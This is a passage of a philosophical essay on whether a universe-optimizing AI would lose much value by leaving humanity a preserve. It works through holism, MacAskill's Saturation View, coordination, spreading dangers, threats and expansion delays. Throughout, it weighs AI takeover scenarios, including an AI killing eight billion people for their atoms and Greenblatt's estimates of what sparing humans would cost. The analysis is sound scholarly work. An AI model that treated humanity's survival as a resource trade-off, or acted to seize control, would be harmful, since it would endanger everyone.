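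How much a flaw in the pattern matters depends on whether the holism is tolerant or brittle. On *tolerant* holism, such as valuing average welfare, the loss shrinks towards nothing as the flaw gets smaller. On *brittle* holism, such as maximin, any flaw, however small, lowers value by a large fixed amount. Only brittle holism can defeat the small-share argument for preserves of every size, since on a tolerant view a small enough preserve does almost no harm. Brittleness would also explain why value might jump at exactly full conversion, a threshold that seemed arbitrary when only quantities were considered.

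Works of art are a natural test, because if anything is valuable as a whole, they are. In 1715 officials in Amsterdam trimmed Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* on all four sides to fit it into the town hall. The painting lost some of its figures but remained a masterpiece. The *Venus de Milo* is admired without its arms, and Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony is one of his most popular. These works are missing a far larger share of the whole than the preserve would take up. If the whole were a painting of sixteen square metres, roughly the size of *The Night Watch*, policy C would correspond to a square with sides of four centimetres. A preserve of one galaxy in 20 billion would be a speck about 0.03 millimetres across, narrower than most human hairs, and one star system would be smaller than an atom.

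Four centimetres could matter a good deal if they covered the captain's face. So a tolerant holist may object to policy C in one place but accept it in another, and L may be well above s. A speck too small to see probably could not have that effect.

Some wholes are brittle, meaning that one small flaw can ruin them. One false step can make a mathematical proof worthless, and one wrong character makes a password useless. But a proof fails because its conclusion depends on every step, whereas the bliss of one galaxy does not depend on what happens in another. An unbeaten season is also brittle, because a single defeat ends it. But a team that wins 37 games out of 38 has still had a superb season, and a fan who thought it half as good as an unbeaten one would care more about the record than about the football.

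Moore's view of beauty creates another difficulty for the brittle holist. He thought that beauty has little or no value unless somebody appreciates it. Nobody can see the whole reachable universe at once, because the expansion of space eventually cuts its galaxies off from each other. Admirers of its perfection would have to contemplate a map or model, which could leave out the preserve. Moore thought that admiring real beauty is significantly better than admiring something imaginary, so admiring a false model would have less value. But an accurate model would show an almost perfect universe, which is surely worth admiring.

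The wish for a blameless cosmos has more to do with justice than with beauty. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore concluded that the best possible world would contain no actual evil. He thought that compassion and the appreciation of tragedy are great goods that require the thought of something bad, but that the bad thing can be imaginary, like the sufferings of King Lear. This blocks one defence of the preserve, that human misery improves the universe as shadows improve a painting. But Moore's conclusion does not support brittle holism, because it leaves open whether a world with very little evil is nearly as good as the best one or far worse.

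If any evil makes the whole universe far worse, the damage has already happened. The history of the universe contains slavery, massacres and hundreds of millions of years of animals being eaten alive, and no optimizer can change that. A preserve for humanity cannot destroy the value of a universe without evil, because that value is already lost. A holist could instead count only what happens from today on, but the optimizer would still have to either leave humans in the universe or kill them all, and someone who wants a blameless universe can hardly choose the killing.

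A preserve that a civilization sets aside for good reasons more plausibly belongs to the design than a region where its machines broke down. A holist might object that a deliberate omission is a worse blemish than a failure, but in art the opposite is often true. Cézanne left patches of bare canvas in many of his late pictures, and viewers accept them as part of the composition more readily than they would accept a tear.

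The best pattern might therefore include the preserve. If it does, L is zero, because the best achievable universe already has humans in it. Even setting aside any value in variety, uniform hedonium is an odd choice for someone who cares about pattern. Chappell points out that people care about the shape of a life as well as the happiness in it, and would rather begin in misery and end in joy than the reverse. A universe's history might also have a better or worse shape. A history in which a civilization outgrows the species that made it and keeps that species safe seems better than one in which it kills its makers for their atoms.

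The preserve's own richness could not justify keeping it. Moore thought that classical art aims at the value of the whole as a whole, while romantic art gives up some of this to make one part as good as possible, and that the results can be equally good. But the happiness in one galaxy is too small a part of the total to make up for even a slight flaw in the pattern. The preserve therefore has to belong to the pattern, and the reasons for thinking that it does also limit its size. Honouring the place where a civilization began would be a reason to keep the Earth and the Sun, and perhaps the stars that people can see at night, but not two million galaxies.

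## Could a human region make the whole better?

Hedonium is monotonous, because the natural way to make it is to copy the most efficient mind everywhere. MacAskill and Christian Tarsney developed the Saturation View, which Forethought published in April 2026. On this view, near-copies of an experience add less and less value, so a universe of identical blissful minds falls far short of the best one. Adding people who are quite unlike hedonium might improve such a universe.

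### The monoculture problem

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same enormous population. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is a perfect copy of the best-off individual in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. But Homogeneity has higher total and average welfare and perfect equality, so total utilitarians, average utilitarians and egalitarians all have to prefer it.

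Two principles that most theories of population ethics accept lead to the same verdict. According to *Pareto*, one world is better than another with the same inhabitants if some of them are better off in it and none are worse off. According to *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement, by Pareto. The resulting world would have the same distribution of welfare as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two would be equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by limiting both principles to cases in which the kinds of lives stay the same.

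He thinks people value variety partly for its own sake, and not only because it helps them learn or serves as a hedge when nobody is sure what is valuable. He expects that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would choose a range of wonderful experiences over reliving the single best moment forever, even if they never got bored. He also points out that the first *David* seems to matter more than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth.

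Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's forum post, replied that nobody can imagine endless repetition without boredom, so the dread of it still affects how we judge the example. This seems right about the endless moment but is less convincing about the *David*, where nobody has to imagine being bored.

### Types, intensity and saturation

The theory sorts experiences into *types* by their qualitative character, such as whether they are joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex. An experience's type does not include how good it feels. The types form a map, with similar types close together.

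Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own place on the map and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A *saturation function*, φ, then turns the total intensity at each place into value. It rises more and more slowly towards a limit of 1. Bad experiences have a separate map that works the same way. The value of a world is the sum over the first map minus the sum over the second:

V = ∫ C(t)·φ(I⁺(t)) dt − ∫ C(t)·φ(I⁻(t)) dt

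I⁺(t) and I⁻(t) are the positive and negative intensities at place t, and C(t) is the most value available there. In effect, the theory counts goods and bads separately at each place.

In replies to his critics, posted on his Substack, MacAskill stresses that a second identical blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and that the value of further copies drops off only when there are a great many of them. He contrasts this with the idea that two identical experiences are literally one experience. On that idea, a perfect copy adds nothing, while a copy with one background object in a different shade adds full value, so the ideal universe would be full of minds that differ only trivially.

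### A universe of nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid in which each cell represents one type. The centre cell is for experiences that barely matter either way, and these affect only their own cell. Every other type spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a type in a corner reaches four cells and a type in the middle of a side reaches six. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a cell half of its possible value and an intensity of 3 gives it three-quarters. The whole grid can approach a value of 9.

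In Forethought's example, a world contains two "red" experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a "purple" one with welfare 6 and a "turquoise" one with welfare −4. Red is in a corner, so its 8 units of welfare add an intensity of 2 to each of four cells. Purple is next to it in the middle of a side and adds 1 to each of six cells, including the four that red reaches. Those four cells have an intensity of 3 and are worth 0.75 each, and the other two have an intensity of 1 and are worth 0.5 each, for a total of 4. Turquoise, in another corner, adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world worth 2.

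A monoculture does badly here. If hedonium belongs to the type in the middle of the top side, it can fill the top two rows almost completely but leaves the bottom row empty, so the value never exceeds 6, however many galaxies the builders convert. If hedonium belongs to a corner type, the value never exceeds 4.

Now suppose that human experiences belong to the type in the middle of the bottom side, and that a human region has a total welfare of 18. This puts 3 units of welfare in each of the six cells in the lower two rows. The middle row is already full, so the humans add almost nothing there, but the value of each of the three cells in the bottom row rises from 0 to 0.75. The value of the universe rises from 6 to about 8.25. The gain would be the same even if there were 10²⁰ units of hedonium for every unit of human happiness, because it comes from how human experiences differ from hedonium.

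A real human region would also contain suffering. Suppose it has a total size of 6, all of one type in the middle of a side. This puts 1 unit of negative intensity in each of six cells and subtracts 3 from the total, which drops to 5.25, lower than without any humans. The region contains three times as much happiness as suffering, but half of the happiness falls on cells that hedonium already fills, while all the suffering falls on cells that were free of it. Suffering of size 3.6, a fifth of the region's happiness, would be enough to cancel the gain.

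MacAskill's choice of unit makes this harder to avoid. He leans towards counting experiences instead of whole lives, partly because counting lives would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the latter are worse off. If experiences are the unit, even excellent lives add their bad experiences to the negative map.

### What a lover of variety would build

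The rise from 6 to 8.25 is no reason to spare humanity, because 6 is the value of a universe that nobody who accepts the theory would build. The fractional loss, L, compares the preserve with the best achievable universe. An optimizer who valued variety would fill the bottom row on purpose, perhaps with humanlike minds that never suffer.

| Universe | Good experiences | Bad experiences | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
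| Hedonium only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hedonium and a happy human region | 8.25 | 0 | 8.25 |
| Hedonium and a human region with suffering | 8.25 | 3 | 5.25 |
| The best varied universe | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The same with a human region with suffering | 9 | 3 | 6 |

In the last row, the humans add nothing new, and their suffering still subtracts 3. The preserve reduces total value by a third. So on the Saturation View, humanity can seem precious in a badly designed universe and harmful in a well-designed one.

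A perfect imitation of human life is also of the same type as the original. An AI could kill everyone, wait a million years and then run a few billion humanlike lives on a computer, and the universe would have much the same variety as if people had survived. Variety is therefore a reason for lives like ours to exist somewhere, but it doesn't show that the people now alive must live them. That requires some other reason, such as their rights or what they would lose by dying.

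The theory also does not favour a future that is mainly human. MacAskill notes in his replies that a future with a wide range of human-inspired lives, but nothing alien or AI-like, might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. Humans would occupy one part of the range of possible lives, and the theory's supporters would want most resources to go to the rest.

Another defence of variety gives a stronger reason to protect actual people. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by trying out different ways of living, as John Stuart Mill thought, and that no theorist can work out the answers in advance. If so, people running their own lives in a preserve might discover goods that the optimizer had missed. The optimizer could reply that new digital societies can make discoveries too, and far more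 quickly. But it would have to let those societies develop freely rather than design them to score well by a standard it had already set, and it would then have less reason to think that it knew the best use for the last galaxy.

### Tiny reach

In the nine-cell model, one type can affect two-thirds of everything that matters, but MacAskill doesn't think this is true of the real map. By default, his full theory has *tiny reach*, meaning each experience affects only a very small part of the map. If τ is the largest fraction of the map's total value that one experience can affect, n experiences can affect at most n × τ. He suggests a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, so we can suppose τ is 10⁻²⁴.

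A person who has a new experience every three seconds for eighty years has a little under a billion experiences. At that rate, the eight billion people alive today will have about 7 × 10¹⁸, which can touch less than a hundred-thousandth of the map. If 1% of these experiences are bad, the bad ones touch less than a ten-millionth of the negative map. Both the gain from humanity's distinctiveness and the harm from its suffering therefore become very small.

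Human experiences resemble each other, so they would fall in the same province of the map, even though a human galaxy would have enough experiences over billions of years to cover the whole map if they were spread out. Suppose this province holds a millionth of the map's value. Then no human region, however large or miserable, can lower the universe's value by more than a millionth of the maximum. By contrast, if all bads count towards a single low limit, a human galaxy that is 1% bad can destroy nearly all of the universe's value.

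This protection has exceptions. The inhabitants of the preserve might create digital minds that suffer in ways no human can, which would spread the harm to other provinces. In one version of the theory, bads have no limit, so neither does the harm from a large region. MacAskill also allows a version with only one type of bad experience, whose effects extend over the whole map, so the misery of one galaxy would not be confined to the human province. He also allows more intense experiences to reach further than mild ones, so agony would affect more of the negative map than ordinary contentment does of the positive one.

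The theory also bears on Häggström's objection that the last galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ blissful beings. MacAskill imagines that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas, or 10³⁶, for a type's value to reach half its limit. Suppose that a hundred billion galaxies hold 10⁵⁶ copies of one blissful mind, and that each mind counts as a single experience. The copies are so far past the halfway point that the last galaxy's 10⁴⁵ add only about 10⁻³¹ of the value one cell of the map can hold. If 10²⁴ equally happy humans live there instead, in an otherwise empty cell, they add about 10⁻¹², which is ten billion billion times as much as the hedonium they displace.

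But the optimizer could also fill that galaxy with 10⁴⁵ blissful minds of a new type. These would achieve almost all the value possible in an empty cell and be worth a trillion times as much as the humans. And if the optimizer spread all 10⁵⁶ minds evenly over 10²⁴ cells, each cell would have 10³², only a ten-thousandth of the number needed to reach half its maximum value. At that level, value is still almost exactly linear, so the last galaxy is worth nearly as much as the first. A preserve then loses about the same share of value as of resources, and Häggström's objection applies almost in full. With these numbers, the reachable universe is too small for the theory to differ much from total utilitarianism, except in how it values monocultures.

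MacAskill welcomes this resemblance. He compares total utilitarianism to Newton's mechanics, which works well except in extreme conditions. He also proposes an alternative curve, φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), which stays close to a straight line for longer as k increases. With k = 10, it differs from a straight line by only about one part in ten thousand at the halfway point.

### Is variety good for anyone?

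The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody, even though the universe becomes more varied.

In his Substack post, MacAskill first replies that the value of variety was always meant as a claim about the pattern of the world. If Thornley's principle rules it out, it also rules out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond what they do for someone's welfare. In his second reply, he returns to choices within one life. A person who chooses many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments less good than they could have been, but there are no grounds for complaint on behalf of those moments if the life as a whole is richer. MacAskill suggests that morality might treat all beings as parts of one collective person.

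The first reply shows that the Saturation View resembles other respectable views in this respect, but Thornley could reject those views too. The second reply depends on an analogy that a commenter on MacAskill's replies found weak. People judge a life as a connected story, but it is less clear that they should judge a universe of strangers that way. Another commenter reported the opposite intuition about single experiences. If he had no memory of the first time, he would rather repeat the more amazing experience than have a lesser new one.

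Thornley's objection is strong against making blissful minds less happy for the sake of diversity, but it has little force against a preserve. The people in the preserve benefit from living there, and the hedonium minds that would otherwise have existed never come into being, so nobody is worse off.

### Duplicates in distant galaxies

On the Saturation View, the value of a happy human life depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere. Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's post, found this very hard to accept. A deep and joyful life could be worth almost nothing because similar lives are common among aliens whom nobody on Earth will ever detect. An AI deciding whether to spare humanity would need to know whether the universe already contained many beings like us.

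MacAskill accepts the dependence but thinks it is milder than in rival theories. If two populations affect entirely separate parts of the map, their values add up, so aliens unlike us don't affect the value of human lives. With tiny reach, most small populations will not overlap. Where they do, he finds the result reasonable. If trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed, it would seem quite natural to create something new rather than another replica.

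Häberli answered that the hard cases in population ethics come from large numbers. Anyone who uses enormous populations to discredit total utilitarianism can't ignore such populations when they cause problems for their own theory. This is a fair point, and it applies to the preserve, since the decision to keep it involves billions of galaxies.

The problem is worst in an infinite universe. If everything possible happens infinitely often, every cell is already full, and a reader of MacAskill's replies worried that nothing anyone does could then add value. MacAskill concedes in his draft that it is hard to see how humanity could fill a part of the map that no other civilization has reached. His preferred remedy is to measure intensity with *hyperreals*, a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life still adds an infinitesimal amount of value. In such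 a universe, converting the last galaxy would also add only an infinitesimal amount, which seems a poor reason to kill eight billion people.

### Suffering becomes cheap

The negative map depends on duplicates in the same way, so the Saturation View shares the "cheap suffering" problem of other theories that put a limit on bads. In the nine-cell universe, the humans' 6 units of suffering subtracted 3. If the universe had already contained 600 units of the same type, another 6 would have subtracted only about 0.0006. As Häberli observed, torture is no less terrible for its victim because others have gone through the same thing. A commenter on MacAskill's replies concluded that the theory might make the suffering of factory-farmed animals count for much less than many people think, since so many animals suffer in similar ways.

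MacAskill partly answers this by setting the limit on bads astronomically high, so that additional suffering counts for little only when there are unimaginable numbers of near-copies. He admits that the problem remains in principle. With a high limit, the suffering of the factory-farmed animals would still matter, because their numbers are tiny by cosmic standards. A high limit would also remove the excuse that human misery in the preserve hardly matters because malfunctioning hedonium has already produced so much of the same kind.

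In its default form, the theory also implies that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, though the version with only one type of bad experience avoids this implication. In the toy model, dividing the 6 units equally between types on opposite sides of the grid increases the harm from 3 to 3.5. MacAskill weakly shares the intuition that varied suffering is worse, but some of his readers do not. JKM, another commenter on Forethought's post, imagined a choice between one torture repeated endlessly and the same torture alternated with a slightly worse one. JKM would choose the repetition, simply because it involves less suffering, but could imagine someone choosing otherwise.

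### Who draws the map?

What the theory implies about a human region depends on how much of the map is human. MacAskill says that the types, the distances between them and the size of each province need not correspond to anything independent of the theory. He chooses them to fit considered moral judgements. For instance, he assumes that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the map, which avoids the conclusion that a vast number of barely happy lives could be better than a utopia. Lammens called this an ad hoc patch and saw no reason why low-welfare lives couldn't be the more diverse ones. Cosmos Institute objects more broadly that if a map is adjusted to fit its author's intuitions, the results will just be those intuitions.

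Fitting a theory to judgements about cases is normal in ethics, and total utilitarians also choose what to add up. But judgements about the preserve differ so much that fitting the Saturation View to them makes it a weak guide to how much value the preserve would give up. A person who loves human life can draw a large human province and conclude that leaving it out would be a great loss, while someone who thinks human pleasures are a crude sample of what is possible can draw a tiny one. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. With the straighter curve and k = 10, the happiness of the human region in the toy model adds 3 to the hedonium universe and its suffering subtracts 5.6, so the total drops from 6 to 3.4 rather than to 5.25.

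## Could one exempt region spoil the benefits of coordination?

Even a total utilitarian, who doesn't value variety or pattern for its own sake, may worry that a human region would reduce what the other galaxies can produce. The builders might need humanity's matter for a joint project, or humans might start a war. In either case the fractional loss, L, could exceed the preserve's share, s, even though value is linear in well-used resources.

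### Pooling matter

Computing, like every other useful activity, produces entropy (roughly, disorder), and a civilization has to put it somewhere. In *Fair division of blackhole negentropy*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed black holes as the ideal place, because the entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. Merging two equal black holes therefore produces one with twice their combined entropy, as *Difference Principle and Black-hole Thermodynamics* (2009) explains. To get the most out of its matter, a civilization needs every owner to contribute to a single black hole, and the people in a preserve would refuse to contribute theirs.

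An exempt region's refusal to coordinate does little damage. The benefits of coordination grow with the square of the resources involved, so withholding a small share s of resources loses a share of about 2s of the benefits. The loss would be large only if returns were far steeper, as some theories allow for giant minds.

In Dai's example, humans would lose nearly all their part of the gains by staying out, while everyone else would lose only a fraction s of theirs. Dai divides the gains by the *Shapley value*, which gives each owner the average amount they would add across all possible orders of joining. For the black hole, each owner's part is their mass times the total mass. If the total is 1, humanity would be due s for joining but could make only s² with its own black hole.

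In practice, nobody could pull 20 billion galaxies together against the expansion of space. If each galaxy had its own black hole and all the holes were the same size, leaving one galaxy out would reduce the total by exactly that galaxy's share. Pooling is also less attractive for black holes used as computers, which Dvali and Osmanov (2023) consider in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*. By their formulas, a hole with ten times the mass stores a hundred times the information but takes a thousand times as long to release it. For a fixed retrieval time, many small holes are better than one big one.

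Other ways of disposing of entropy don't reward pooling at all. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, criticize the idea that advanced aliens are lying dormant until the universe gets colder and computing takes less energy. They argue that the resource that matters is *negentropy*, the difference between the maximum entropy a system could have and the entropy it has now. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of computing error at any time, whatever the temperature of space. In their model of a warm reservoir in a colder universe, the number of errors a civilization can erase is proportional to the reservoir's heat capacity. Twice as much of the same matter can erase twice as many errors, so L equals s.

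They do find that waiting becomes worthwhile once a civilization controls and has used up all the matter it can access. But this affects only when the civilization should compute, so it isn't the threshold at full conversion that would defeat the small-share argument. The civilization could treat a preserve as matter it can't access. Bennett and colleagues hope that such a civilization would keep a few stars as "a grand public art project", since this would use only a small fraction of all resources.

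### Weakest links

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production is named after the rubber seal whose failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes n tasks, and each worker's quality, q, is the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so one worker with a quality of zero reduces output to zero, however well the others work. If each of 20 billion galaxies were one task, leaving a single galaxy to humanity could reduce the output of all the others to zero.

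But a civilization would be foolish to organize itself like this. Even if every galaxy did all but a billionth of its task correctly, total output would be about two billionths of the maximum. Kremer also found that firms in his model group workers of similar quality together, because a careless worker does the most damage in a careful team. An optimizer that followed the model would use a preserve to keep humanity out of the joint work.

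Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, described a similar problem in 1983. On a low-lying island, each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so everybody's protection depends on the least conscientious citizen. Economists call this kind of shared protection a *weakest-link* good.

A separated region doesn't have to be a link in production, because galaxies can supply themselves. Blissful minds in the Andromeda galaxy can get all their energy and spare parts there, without anything from the Milky Way. If the builders wanted a product that took many galaxies to make, they could design it for one galaxy fewer, or include spares, as engineers do for any machine with many parts. But galaxies may still depend on each other for protection, because a danger that starts in the most careless region could spread to the rest.

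### Dangers that spread

If a free human region has a one in a thousand chance of ruining everything, the expected loss is 0.1%, a hundred million times the 10⁻¹¹ share of resources used by a preserve the size of the Milky Way. Making the preserve smaller may not help much, since one laboratory on one planet could be enough. The danger also lasts as long as the preserve does. Over a billion years, humans would have to hold the annual risk to about 10⁻¹² to keep the total risk at one in a thousand, and to 10⁻²⁰ to bring the total down to the preserve's share of resources.

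Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists dangers that could destroy a civilization of any size. They include self-replicating machines that hunt down life, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact), and vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a more stable state. That collapse would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and gives them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilization if released. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible and a 100% chance of ending such a civilization if triggered. Stone calls these figures best guesses.

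Stone's central point is that a single actor could start such a disaster, so the risk grows with time and with the number of independent actors. If each of a hundred million star systems had a one in a billion chance of starting one per century, the total risk would be nearly 10% per century. One extra human system would add only about one in a billion per century. The argument therefore counts mainly against having many independent settlements, including any hedonium colonies that drifted from their instructions.

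Decades ago, Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that if a single self-replicating probe's copies multiplied exponentially, they could convert the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010). They concluded that any species clever enough to build such probes would see the danger. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, thinks machines can copy their instructions so reliably that we shouldn't overestimate the risk of predatory mutants. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues instead that copying errors build up until the probes break down, so they never get far from home. If he is right, such errors would limit the danger, but they might also keep the builders' own machines from reaching billions of galaxies. Neither argument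 rules out a probe that somebody carefully designs as a weapon.

Distance gives some protection, especially against local dangers. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that threats to a species' survival shrink as it spreads, and that settling a nearby star removes the risk of extinction from a war between planets. For dangers that travel, a commenter on Stone's essay suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could escape, but concedes that most of the future's value could still be lost. The damage also depends on how fast the danger travels. A swarm moving at half the speed of light can reach only about an eighth of the galaxies that a light-speed disaster could, and the most distant galaxies would have billions of years of bliss before anything arrived.

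Opinions about defence differ more. Another commenter thinks that a civilization with even one Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, is virtually invulnerable unless current physics is badly wrong. Stone expects attackers to win in the long run, because destroying things has always been easier than protecting them. For example, a nuclear war could destroy a country in an hour that took centuries to build.

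With a preserve, however, the two sides are very unequal. If humanity has one star system, the builders could assign a thousand others to guard it and still use only 10⁻¹⁹ of their resources. The guards would have to watch constantly, as Hanson notes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*. Under policy C, where humans get a ten-thousandth of the universe, the same ratio of guards would use 10% of all resources. So a small preserve is much easier to contain, although its inhabitants may be able to build the same weapons.

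Guards might shoot down a swarm of probes, but they could not stop vacuum decay once it had begun, so the only protection is to prevent the experiment. This is a reason for agreed limits on dangerous technology, which are compatible with a preserve. Humans would be exempt from having their region optimized for the best overall outcome, but they could still be bound by safety rules. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that a strategic AI would in any case keep its own replicating machines slow, controlled and auditable.

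Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging whether limits on digital minds are fair by asking whether we would accept them for human beings in similar circumstances. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably ration births or require parents to post a bond. Similarly, people who could destroy galaxies could reasonably accept inspections, provided the builders accepted them too.

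Such limits would intrude on daily life far less than a ban on nearly all severe suffering, at least if the dangerous equipment is large and conspicuous. It may not be, since a self-replicating machine might fit in a garage. Stone adds that these rules, too, would have to be in place before settlers leave for other stars. In the follow-up *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone admits that the original essay left the solutions very open.

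The relevant risk, though, is the extra risk of leaving a preserve instead of converting everything. An AI that can safely kill eight billion people and seize the Solar System can presumably also inspect humanity's laboratories. If an AI were too weak to carry out those inspections, attacking people would be a serious risk too. The inspections and the attack are not equally hard, since the inspections have to work for billions of years and the attack has to succeed only once. But the added risk should be well below the risk from an unsupervised region, and most of it would come from failures of supervision that the builders could work to prevent.

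### Threats

Threats from people in a free region could also do harm. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. Humans could similarly threaten to fill their region with tormented digital minds.

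If value is linear, the size of the region limits the threat. Suppose resources spent on torment do n times as much harm as the same resources spent on bliss do good. A preserve filled with torment then reduces total value by the fraction (1 + n) × s. With n = 1,000, this is about 10% under policy C, but only about 10⁻⁸ for a preserve the size of the Milky Way, so the builders would have no reason to give up much to prevent it. If goods have an upper limit and bads do not, the same torment could outweigh everything good in the universe.

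Forethought concludes that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to threats that are carried out, and that preventing them is worth a considerable sacrifice. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with the right values could lose most of their resources to extortion, partly because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Forethought says it has not looked deeply into the subject. Little has been published on it, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

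This is a reason to regulate bargaining among everyone who has power. Getting rid of humanity would remove only one possible extortionist. A human region around a single star would be among the weakest parties unless it had a weapon that could destroy everyone else. With such a weapon, it could demand half the universe, so the limits on dangerous technology would also remove most of its power to extort.

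### Starting from Earth

The share s also doesn't account for location, and the expansion begins on Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would find Earth's oceans useful as coolant and its rock useful as material for probes. Leaving them alone would delay the expansion, and galaxies would move out of reach during the delay. Keeping the planet habitable also takes work, since a swarm of solar collectors would block its sunlight and could overheat it with waste heat. The page is mainly about whether an AI would care enough to preserve humans, but the delay would be a loss even for builders who did care.

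Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth itself would mean a larger loss than keeping people in shelters, but still probably less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might mean losing a trillionth.

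A rough calculation supports him. The farthest galaxies a ship could ever reach are now about 16 billion light years away, and each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about one part in five billion a year.

| Cause of the delay | Length | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number lost, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans alive, Greenblatt's likely limit | 1 month | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 |
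| Keeping humans alive, his very likely limit | 1 year | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 |
| Launching from the nearest star, which ships reach at half the speed of light | 8.5 years | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 30 |
| Launching only from Andromeda, which ships reach at nearly the speed of light | 2.5 million years | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 million |

For a small preserve, the delay matters far more than the resources inside it. One star system holds 10⁻²² of the total resources, but a month's delay loses more than a hundred billion times as much. Shrinking the preserve to a single planet or town would therefore barely reduce the total loss.

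The last row shows how much the terms of a preserve can matter. If humans kept the whole Milky Way and allowed no industry in it, the builders would have to start again in Andromeda and would lose nine million galaxies. Humans could avoid nearly all of that loss by letting the builders launch from Mercury or a nearby uninhabited star.

The absolute loss is still enormous. Even counting only biological humans, delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster by a month loses nearly 3 × 10²⁰ potential lives, at the rate given in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). Anyone who agrees with Häggström that a galaxy is too much to give up will probably think the same of a month's delay.

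Greenblatt makes some exceptions to his estimate. One is a race between AIs that can't coordinate, where an AI that slows down to protect people might lose a substantial fraction of its resources to the rest. The loss to the universe is much smaller if its rivals would use the resources equally well. Another exception is an impatient AI. If value shrinks by 1% for every year of waiting, a month's delay loses about 0.08% of the value, fifty million times the figure in the table. Distant galaxies are then worth almost nothing, because nobody can use them for millions of years, and most of the value lies in what the builders can reach within a century or two. The Solar System would be a large part of that, so humanity's share would no longer be small. The small-share argument therefore depends on patience, though total utilitarians usually reject such discounting anyway.

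### What other powers might want

So far, coordination has been a reason to convert the human region, but it could equally be a reason to spare it. Forethought imagines a bargain in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a utopia and total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it wants without fighting, and total utilitarians give up only a very small share of the reachable galaxies to secure that cooperation.

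*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) extends the idea to powers beyond Earth. Bostrom uses *cosmic host* to mean whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole, such as galactic civilizations, gods, or the operators of a simulation in which we live. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several independent ways one could. Its members might share norms, just as countries have the Geneva Convention, and Bostrom argues that any superintelligence we build should respect those norms. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.

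Several of Bostrom's suggestions favour a preserve. The norms might let each civilization use some of its resources for its own purposes. The host might judge a newcomer by its methods, and he suspects a hard maximizing attitude could itself be wrong. He also thinks the direct effects of delay would probably matter little to the host, because a century more or less is negligible on an astronomical timescale. Humans could be agreeable neighbours, since they would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

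Greenblatt discusses humanity's survival more explicitly. He thinks aliens might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive, either after meeting it or through acausal trade, which requires no meeting. Most aliens may have better uses for their resources. But sparing humanity takes so few resources that a handful of sympathetic aliens could compensate the AI for them, provided it cares about what they offer.

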